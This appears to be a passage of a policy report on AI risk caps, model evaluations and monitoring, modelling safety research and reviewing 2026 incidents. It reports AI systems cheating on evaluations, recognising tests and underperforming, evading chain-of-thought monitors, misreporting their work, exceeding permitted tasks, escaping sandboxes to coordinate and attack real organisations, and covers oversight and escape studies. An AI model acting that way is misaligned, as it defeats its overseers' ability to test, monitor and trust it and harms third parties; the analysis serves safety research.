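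The laboratory has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12-month lead. Meeting the cap takes at least 17.2 months at baseline safety productivity, and halving productivity doubles that time. The laboratory can therefore meet both the cap and the deadline only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the baseline. Below that, no combination of pauses, floors and slower training can meet both, and the regulator has to give up the deadline or raise the cap. The lowest cap that any laboratory could meet in 30 months is 0.082 a month if research is half as productive as in the baseline, and 0.48 a month if it is a quarter as productive.

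Even a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because a laboratory that spends all its compute on safety never builds the final model. The plan described earlier, which begins with a year of pure safety research, needs a productivity of 0.69. After that year, the laboratory follows its original path with 12.5 percent of its compute and spends the rest on safety. It needs 4.74 units of knowledge instead of 4.05, because the last advance brings a step hazard as large as the state hazard. Nobody has shown whether some other plan would work at a productivity between 0.57 and 0.69.

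These figures assume Gan's requirement curve. At the baseline productivity, a laboratory can learn at most 7.07 units in 30 months, enough to offset a final hazard almost 1,200 times the cap. If the final hazard is higher than that, the laboratory cannot meet both the cap and the deadline, even with productive research.

A fixed curve causes a different problem. Suppose the state hazard is constant at about 0.15 a month, which also gives a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. The laboratory then needs only 1.12 units, which it could learn in under five months. But it starts with no safety knowledge, so it exceeds the cap on the first day. Pausing development doesn't bring it into compliance, because the danger comes from the model already in use. The laboratory would have to withdraw that model until it had learned enough.

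### When a cap raises the risk

A laboratory can obey the cap and still face a high risk of catastrophe. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed.

Gan simulates a laboratory that develops at full speed until its hazard reaches the cap, then slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute to safety research. It reaches the cap in month 13.1, with a cumulative hazard of 0.20. At the baseline productivity, it then spends almost 17 months at the cap, which adds about 0.83. The probability of catastrophe is 64.5 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

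If research is weaker, the laboratory has to slow down more, and the lower monthly risk adds up over many more months. About 24 months at the cap are enough to bring the probability back to 75 percent.

| Safety productivity | Delay | Approximate time at the cap | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 months | 17 months | 64.5% |
| Half | 25 months | 30 months | 81.6% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 57 months | 95.1% |

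As in the earlier comparisons, Gan rescales the danger of the models so that full speed always gives a probability of 75 percent. If the models stay as dangerous as in the baseline, full speed at half productivity gives 93.5 percent, and the cap lowers that to 88.1 percent. So at half productivity the cap does harm with rescaling but helps without it, because full speed is a much worse alternative when the models are more dangerous. At a quarter of the productivity, the cap does harm either way, though without rescaling it raises the probability only from 97.9 to 98.6 percent.

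Rescaling suits a regulator who trusts the 75 percent forecast. Keeping the models' danger fixed makes more sense for a regulator who knows the requirement curve but not how well research works. At half productivity, the choice hardly matters for a country with a 12-month lead, because the delay is much longer than the lead under both conventions (25 months under one and 33 under the other).

Gan also tests the cap in the ten versions of the model that the earlier sections used for floors and pauses. Each version has its own cap, set to make the delay exactly 12 months. Full speed again gives 75 percent.

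| Version | Change in probability of catastrophe, in points |
|---|---|
| Research a quarter as productive | +24.5 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | +23.9 |
| Research half as productive | +20.8 |
| Only half of knowledge carries over | +1.9 |
| Baseline | −10.5 |
| A quarter of the danger comes after takeoff | −19.8 |
| The final model's state hazard persists | −52.3 |
| Research 1.5 times as productive | −60.1 |
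| Productivity triples as capability rises | −65.0 |
| Research output grows with total compute | −73.7 |

In the worst version, the probability reaches 99.5 percent within 30 months. That implies an average hazard of more than 0.17 a month, so the cap must be over three times as high as in the baseline. With weak research, the laboratory can meet the deadline only under a loose cap, and it then spends about a year at a level of danger it would otherwise pass through in weeks. Where safety research also advances capability, moving compute to safety doesn't slow the laboratory enough, so it has to give some of that compute to customers instead and learns less as a result.

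The AI Futures Project prefers a cap to compute floors partly because a cap slows development late, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI systems can help with safety research. Gan's results support this only where late research is better. The cap beats the floors in two of the ten versions, where productivity triples or research output grows with total compute, and by less than three points in each. In the other versions, the floors do better because they add more learning early.

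Much of the danger comes from how the simulated laboratory complies with the cap. At the baseline productivity, it could start with a year of pure safety research and meet the same cap with the same 12-month delay, but with a 2 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 64.5 percent. A regulator could make a cap much safer by also requiring early safety research, though customers would be worse off.

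A cap can also rule out the best time to start a pause. In the version where productivity triples and half of all knowledge fades, a 12-month pause works best if it starts at month 9.2. With a cap of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. An earlier pause leaves too little knowledge to protect the final models, and a later one starts after the laboratory has already exceeded the cap. The best permitted pause lowers the probability by 43.2 percentage points, compared with 47.9 without the cap.

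### Fixing the risk or fixing the date

With compute floors, the laboratory in Gan's baseline finishes in month 30 however well safety research works, and only the risk varies. A cap puts a known limit on the hazard, but the delay can range from one year to more than four. Gan compares this to the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 analysis of prices and quantities. A pollution tax fixes the price of emissions but leaves the amount uncertain, while permits fix the amount but leave the cost uncertain.

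The choice for AI depends on whether unexpected danger or unexpected delay would be worse. A country whose rival is a year behind can't wait four years, so it would probably abandon a strict cap just when research proved disappointing. Some proposals put the date first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a US framework that requires a government evaluation before release but doesn't let the evaluators block a model. If they miss their deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

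In Gan's model of two countries, a cap in the leading country lowers the danger from its own AI models but raises the global probability of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. This happens because the delay comes late, as it does with the research-model lag.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about the American lead. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't draw on American progress. On this view, limiting American companies' compute or research methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. In both this account and Gan's, the follower depends heavily on copying. But ChinaTalk considers limits on inputs and longer waits before release, neither of which concentrates the delay at the end the way a cap on monthly risk does.

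Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, reach a more favourable result for adaptive limits, which change as evidence arrives. They model a dangerous technology that society can't reverse after acquiring it. People learn about the danger both by developing the technology and by waiting, and restraint today has option value because it leaves them able to halt tomorrow. An adaptive speed limit is robust to how firms learn and what they want. It is also the only robust rule that is *time-consistent*, meaning the regulator has no reason to abandon it later.

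Such a limit applies to the pace of development, which is easier to observe than a hazard. But in their model, the drawback of waiting is that people are impatient. In Gan's, waiting also prolongs exposure to the models that already exist. That exposure is why a cap can do harm when research is weak, so their result offers little reassurance about that case. They also judge the 2023 call for a pause premature, because people had since learned a great deal from stronger models without significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

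### What better evidence would be worth

A regulator can promise both a cap and a deadline only if the promise holds at the lowest productivity it can't rule out. If that productivity is 0.69 of the baseline, Gan's laboratory must begin with the full year of safety research and give customers nothing until month 30. Customers lose everything they would have received in the first two years, and 13 percent of the value of five years of services.

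If evidence rules out anything below the baseline, the laboratory needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research. After that, it gives 38.9 percent of its compute to customers, 40.1 percent to safety and 21 percent to capability. The five-year loss falls to 4.1 percent. The saving is worth about 1.2 times all the services customers would have received in the first two years at full speed. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months, the same kind of evidence cuts the loss from 43 percent to 6.1 percent.

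Part of this saving comes from a smaller safety margin. If productivity is at the baseline, the more cautious plan leaves a 2 percent probability of catastrophe and the less cautious one leaves 8 percent. Gan doesn't estimate the value of that difference, so the saving in services isn't the full value of information. The evidence also has to rule out very low productivity. A study that only raised the average estimate wouldn't let the regulator promise anything more.

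### Whether anyone can measure the hazard

Gan describes the model's measurement of hazard as idealized. A real regulator couldn't learn the hazard from a company's record. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, a company has an 89 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe for a year, and at 2 percent the chance is still 79 percent. A year without a catastrophe is therefore very weak evidence that the company met a 1 percent cap.

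Assessors have to rely on judgement instead, and their mistakes could be large. If they underestimate the hazard by a factor of ten, a laboratory will seem to comply when it is 2.3 units short of the knowledge it needs. At the baseline productivity, closing that gap would take almost ten months of learning at the fastest possible rate.

The AI Futures Project shares some of these doubts. It expects companies to pressure the assessors, and it worries that a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it dislikes. It also points out that an outside assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains no quantitative risk estimates.

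Assessors may sometimes have no usable estimate of the risk. According to Rodriguez, testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, and the company released it anyway. A cap needs a rule for when there is no estimate. If a missing estimate counts as exceeding the cap, the cap becomes a pause with no end date. If it counts as complying, the cap imposes no limit when people understand the danger least.

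Better access for outside evaluators would help, and Amodei has proposed placing them inside AI companies with ongoing, employee-like access, according to Holland & Knight. But a reader replying to the AI Futures Project noted that METR's similar access at Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could narrow it if an audit threatened to constrain training. Another reader contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right of entry.

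Assessors who disagree about the level of risk may still agree on which of two plans is riskier, so their work could be useful before anyone trusts their numbers. The AI Futures Project would introduce simpler rules first and move to a cap once assessors had prepared for it. It warns that a badly run cap could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

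## Evaluations of what models can and will do

Independent assessors need evidence to judge a company's risk, and much of it comes from evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks or staged situations and record what it does. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, for example whether it can write software or break into a computer network. Alignment evaluations test whether it will cheat, deceive its users or exceed its instructions when it has the chance.

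Evaluations could help estimate how fast safety requirements grow by showing how capable the newest model is, whether safeguards that worked for one generation still work for the next, and how much protection each unit of safety work adds. Developers measure capability all the time, though one of the best-known measures no longer gives reliable numbers for the strongest models. They also measure how well safeguards work, but these measurements only partly show whether old safeguards still work on new models. Nobody seems to have measured how much protection a unit of safety work adds.

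### How capable is the newest model?

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *50 percent time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

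| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding attempts where the model cheated leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

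How much an error of this size matters depends on how safety requirements grow with capability. If time horizon were the right scale for capability, a fixed requirement would be the same at 270 hours as at 11.3. A proportional requirement would be 24 times as high, and one that grows as the square of capability would be about 570 times as high.

Drawing the curve also requires a long record of comparable measurements, which is hard to keep. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also has limited capacity, so it measures some new models after a delay and others not at all.

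METR's independence was limited, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Do old safeguards hold for new models?

A developer can attack a new model with methods that worked on its predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such tests of Astra, which the company released in September 2026. Automated attackers wrote prompts to trick earlier models into giving dangerous help, and half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra refused most of the prompts. It also resisted 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads), up from 96.23 percent.

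The share of successful injections therefore fell about eighteenfold. But Astra had new safety training, so the improvement reflects the combined effect of old safeguards and new work. To test whether the old safeguards still hold, a developer would have to give the new model only the previous generation's safety training and attack it again. To measure how much a unit of safety work achieves, the developer would also have to record how much work went into the improvement, and someone would have to estimate how much a drop in successful attacks lowers the chance of catastrophe. Without that estimate, any value for safety productivity in Gan's model is a guess.

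A newer model can also do better on one safety test and worse on another. OpenAI tested whether models given difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises in which a model could tamper with outside software that its target relied on, although this was out of bounds. Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 percent of runs and Astra in 29.2 percent, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

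OpenAI's figures alone would lead a reader to conclude that one generation of safety work had solved the problem, and the institute's that the problem had become more than four times as bad. The safeguards on the public version don't explain the difference, because both tests ran without them. More likely, the model had learned to stay within its limits in one kind of situation but not in another, which would make either test alone a poor guide to the safety requirement.

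### What a misleading test is worth

The earlier payoff table shows roughly how much a wrong result matters. If the three curves are equally likely, a planner without a test chooses sustained spending, and an accurate test of whether the requirement is fixed is worth 4. Suppose the test is always right when the requirement is fixed, but also gives the result "fixed" with probability q when it isn't.

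A planner who trusts the test chooses the one-off programme after "fixed" and sustained spending otherwise. On the proportional and convex curves, the one-off programme averages 0 and sustained spending averages 7, so each wrong result loses 7 on average. One of these two curves is correct two times in three, so the value of the test is:

4 − (2/3) × 7q = 4 − 4.67q

At q = 0.3, the test is worth 2.6. When q is above 0.86, a planner who always trusts the test would do better without it.

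A planner who knows q is never worse off for having the test, apart from the cost of running it. If the test result is "fixed", the requirement really is fixed with probability 1/(1 + 2q), which is 62.5 percent at q = 0.3. Once q passes 0.86, that probability drops below 37 percent and sustained spending is the better choice whatever the result, so the test has no value and the planner ignores it.

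However, a test that helps on average can still lead to a worse payoff on a particular curve. The next table compares each payoff with that of sustained spending, the choice without a test.

| Information | Fixed | Proportional | Convex | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the curve | +12 | 0 | +4 | +5.33 |
| Accurate test of "fixed or not" | +12 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| The same test with q = 0.3 | +12 | −2.4 | −1.8 | +2.6 |

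The losses are larger if the one-off programme would fail catastrophically on the convex curve. If the programme's payoff there is −40 instead of −4, the test breaks even at q = 0.24, and a planner who always follows the test at q = 0.3 loses 1 on average. False alarms are less serious. If the test misses a fixed requirement with probability r but makes no other errors, its value is 4 × (1 − r), which is never negative because the planner continues sustained spending after a false alarm.

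A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If each test has q = 0.3 and the planner acts on "fixed" only when both tests give that result, both are wrong 9 percent of the time, and the pair is worth 3.58. If both are wrong for the same reason, the second test adds nothing. This could easily happen if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

### When the model knows it is a test

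*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in an alignment test. This affected how often it misbehaved, so the results partly measured whether the model had noticed it was being tested.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces this reasoning to the training that made o3 more capable, before any safety training. During that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model voiced such suspicions rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, even though the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

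The reasoning also depended on what the model stood to lose. In one test, o3 learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. As training went on, it reasoned more and more about being tested. This increase did not occur when the testers said that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, misconduct fell from 95.2 percent before its later safety training to 0.7 percent in the released model, and reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to keep reasoning about grading and oversight out of its written thoughts.

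In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. They showed 12 models transcripts from 13 benchmarks and from ordinary use, and asked questions such as whether anyone would suffer if an answer were subtly wrong. Given a random pair with one transcript of each kind, the models could pick out the test 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

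The ability is hard to measure precisely. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model could understate a model's ability by up to 8 percentage points on that scale. The scores also depended on which model had written the replies in the ordinary transcripts. More importantly, the scores measure what models can recognise when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

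Newer models don't always voice more suspicion. Forkast reports that Apollo found it in 43 percent of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 but only 16 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast puts the figure at 41.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. These figures may not be fully comparable, and a drop could mean that a model notices less or only that it writes less down.

There is also evidence that models behaving differently in tests is a smaller problem than it looks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. Outside testers could use that method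 only if a developer let them work on the model's internals.

For now, a clean result on a model that often recognises tests is weak evidence. Apollo itself said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. In the payoff calculation, this amounts to treating q as close to 1. Transformer also quotes OpenAI's admission that it would probably not notice if the model underperformed on purpose.

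GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassured METR, because a company that catches and reports this would probably catch worse. METR may become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to hide their faults. A planner who treats every drop in visible misconduct as progress could therefore raise q without knowing it.

### Tests that reach real organisations

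A test can also do direct harm. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for cases where a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models entered the systems of three real organisations.

The exercises required the models to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's instructions, there was no internet access, but the models did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and continued in all four runs even after recognising that the system was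 real.

Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third model, which Anthropic was using only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real. The earliest incidents happened in April, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

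Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a test by Irregular in May, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. It guessed or found passwords, and stopped each time it identified the company as real. Google saw no need to publish the incidents because it believed its safety measures had worked. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August and said it involved neither an escape from the test environment nor a sophisticated attack, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident of its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

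In the Anthropic incidents, the models mistook real systems for parts of a test, which is the reverse of evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed 2026. Making tests more realistic so that models can't recognise them may also make it harder for a model to notice when it has left the test.

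The accidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and better isolation would have prevented them. But developers often run capability tests without the usual safeguards to learn what the underlying model can do. The danger of a badly contained test therefore grows with the model's abilities, and if safety requirements follow a convex curve, safe testing may itself need much more effort with each generation. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began the review, so it also temporarily lost the information those tests provide.

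### Results that speed up a race

Developers also advertise their capability results, which could encourage rivals to hurry. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it said the model had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

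Nobody has measured how much such results speed up competitors, but Gan's racing model gives a rough idea of how much a speedup would matter. In that model, one extra month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by 0.083, so a published result that made every laboratory finish a month earlier would add about that much and raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 77 percent. Evaluators could reduce this risk by giving detailed capability results only to the people who have to act on them, though this would make the results harder for the public to check.

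### A test that stopped a release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

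GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks. It did worse on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and also stay within its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. This is a small piece of evidence that a more capable version can need more safety work before release, but it doesn't show whether the requirement curve is proportional or convex.

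OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after shelving its predecessor. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems a few days before the shelving, and had resumed by the November release after cutting off those systems' internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public OpenAI model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded to the new models' risk ratings with more monitoring and stricter filters.

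The tests were probably a major reason OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, though the company was also under heavy scrutiny after a summer of accidents. The faults were visible, the delay was short, and OpenAI chose the standard and applied it to itself. This case does not show that a company would act on a more ambiguous result or one that called for a delay of years.

### When a result is worth having

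Evaluations are most valuable on the fixed curve, where a correct result gives the planner the confidence to make the large one-off investment. On the proportional curve, a planner who already favours sustained spending gains nothing from even a perfect test and still pays for it. Evaluations are therefore a fragile bet by this report's definitions, although a planner loses little by running a cheap, well-contained test if its users know how often it is wrong.

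In the table, perfect knowledge is worth 4 on the convex curve, but only because the planner can switch from sustained spending to capacity (the ability to notice danger and respond). Without that option, the best choice is sustained spending, which yields 2 with or without the test. The average value of perfect knowledge then falls from 5.33 to 4, and all of the remaining value comes from the fixed curve.

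The response also has to be quick. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed crosses the last quarter of the capability range in one month. If an evaluation takes a month, its warning would come after the final model exists, and a regulator would still have to decide what to do.

As with promises to limit risk, a developer has the strongest reason to ignore a bad result when the curve is convex, so someone else may need the power to stop the release. Under the US framework mentioned earlier, government evaluators could have tested GPT-6.1 Astra and found the same faults, but they could not have blocked its release.

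## Monitoring of models in use

Monitoring continues while a model is in use, and a good monitor can raise an alarm within minutes, whereas evaluations mostly happen before release and their results can arrive too late to act on. Monitoring includes watching customers for misuse, watching what AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) do and write in their reasoning, and collecting incident reports from many companies. The costs of these activities grow in different ways, so a company could easily afford one and fall behind on another.

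### What monitoring costs

A company that watches for misuse has to screen every conversation, so the compute needed for screening grows with use. Suppose the company handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are attempts at serious misuse. A filter that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest raises about a million alarms, only 90 of them real. That is too many for people to read, so a second AI system, which uses more compute than the filter, has to sort them first. If the filter uses 1 percent as much compute as the conversation, and the second system uses as much as the conversation, screening adds about 2 percent to the company's compute. If the number of conversations doubles, screening takes twice as much compute but still adds about 2 percent.

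Stronger models can raise that share because each missed case may do more harm. For GPT-6 Astra, its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, OpenAI improved how its safeguards handle misuse that spans several conversations, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also expects false alarms to interrupt customers' legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

The compute needed to monitor agents grows with volume too, but it also depends on how much more capable the agent is than its monitor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the compute used to run the monitored models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system's layers. Detectors called activation probes, which take little compute, check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns.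 An AI reviewer reads what they flag, plus a random 5 percent of what they pass, and an investigating agent reconstructs the events in suspicious cases. The reviewer has to understand what the agent is doing, which gets harder as agents improve. A company could use a copy of the agent as the reviewer, but the copy would be untrustworthy if the agent was.

The cost of incident reporting depends on the number and complexity of incidents, and hardly rises as models improve or people use them more. METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack took six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

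### How oversight changes as models improve

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. They set language models against each other in four games, with one side trying to keep control and the other trying to deceive it or escape. Each model got a separate Elo rating for each role. In this chess rating system, a 400-point advantage means winning about ten games for every one lost. They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

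A model's skill in a role is expected to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play it, then rise in a straight line, then level off when there is nothing left to gain. The slope of the rising part shows how much each side benefits from greater general capability.

Engels and colleagues used these slopes to estimate the success of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one, and so on. Control fails if any step fails. The last column gives the estimated success rate with the best number of steps, when the final model's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

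| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general capability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the result for Debate is weaker than it looks. All four rates fall further as the gap widens.

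The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The researchers told models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and another model judged the wargames, so the results may not show whether a real escape would succeed. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for any real monitoring system, but the slopes are useful for thinking about the requirement curve.

Let r be the attacker's slope divided by the overseer's. To keep the same success rate, the overseer must gain r points of general capability for every point the attacker gains. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the overseer's compute must grow in proportion to the attacker's compute raised to the power r. The overseer's compute requirement is then fixed if r is 0, proportional to the attacker's compute if r is 1, and convex in the attacker's compute if r is greater than 1.

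The next table applies this to OpenAI's 20 percent overhead, assuming the monitored model's compute per task grows tenfold. The values of r are invented, and Engels and colleagues don't make this calculation.

| r | Game with a similar pattern | New monitoring overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Debate, Wargames | 2% |
| 0.5 | Mafia | 6.3% |
| 1 | – | 20% |
| 2 | Backdoor Code | 200% |

Money alone can't solve the problem in the last row, because the monitor would eventually have to be stronger than the model it watches. A company that suspects its own strongest model has no such monitor.

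The pattern in Backdoor Code may not last, though. The stronger attackers had an advantage because they wrote working flaws more often, not because they hid them better, and that advantage has to level off once nearly all their flaws work. The requirement could then be convex at first and flatten later, like the safety tax with a peak described in the opening section.

A favourable slope isn't enough either. In Wargames, only the overseer improves with general capability, yet its success rate is the lowest of the four games because it starts so far behind. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight that have favourable slopes and also favour the overseer from the start.

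### Reading a model's reasoning

Monitors have had an advantage of this kind because they can read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before an answer or action. If a monitor catches 90 percent of violations with this access, and the access adds 200 Elo points, the monitor would catch only 74 percent without it.

*Monitorability* is how well an observer can identify important aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra said that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's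 *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company calling the decrease "substantial".

Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra better aligned overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

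The number of flags is hard to interpret when monitorability is falling. If, hypothetically, the monitors caught 80 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 40 percent of Astra's, half as many flags for Astra would mean that it misbehaved just as often. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved, but the number of flags alone can't show whether it is.

The decrease probably has general causes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, can give it more control over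 its written reasoning, as can training on text from other models. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says there is a "very high" chance that reasoning-based monitoring won't be able to do its present job in a year. That may be too pessimistic, but the requirements for reasoning-based monitoring now look unlikely to stay fixed, so the monitors would have to improve just to catch as much as before.

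Competition could speed up the decline in monitorability. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can think more before writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the EU's code of practice already calls for monitorability reports to be filed with the AI Office.

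### What monitoring missed at OpenAI

Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, though it would have been easy to monitor. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards off. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave each other messages through an internal service for installing software and used flaws in the same service to reach the internet.

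METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most already had the answer they needed but joined in case the scorer also checked how they had got it. The scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

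OpenAI's technical report shows that people had noticed parts of the problem well before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the board's importance |
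| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to the hacking tests and advised that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the software service, and staff found that someone had taken it over | OpenAI closed the known holes, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

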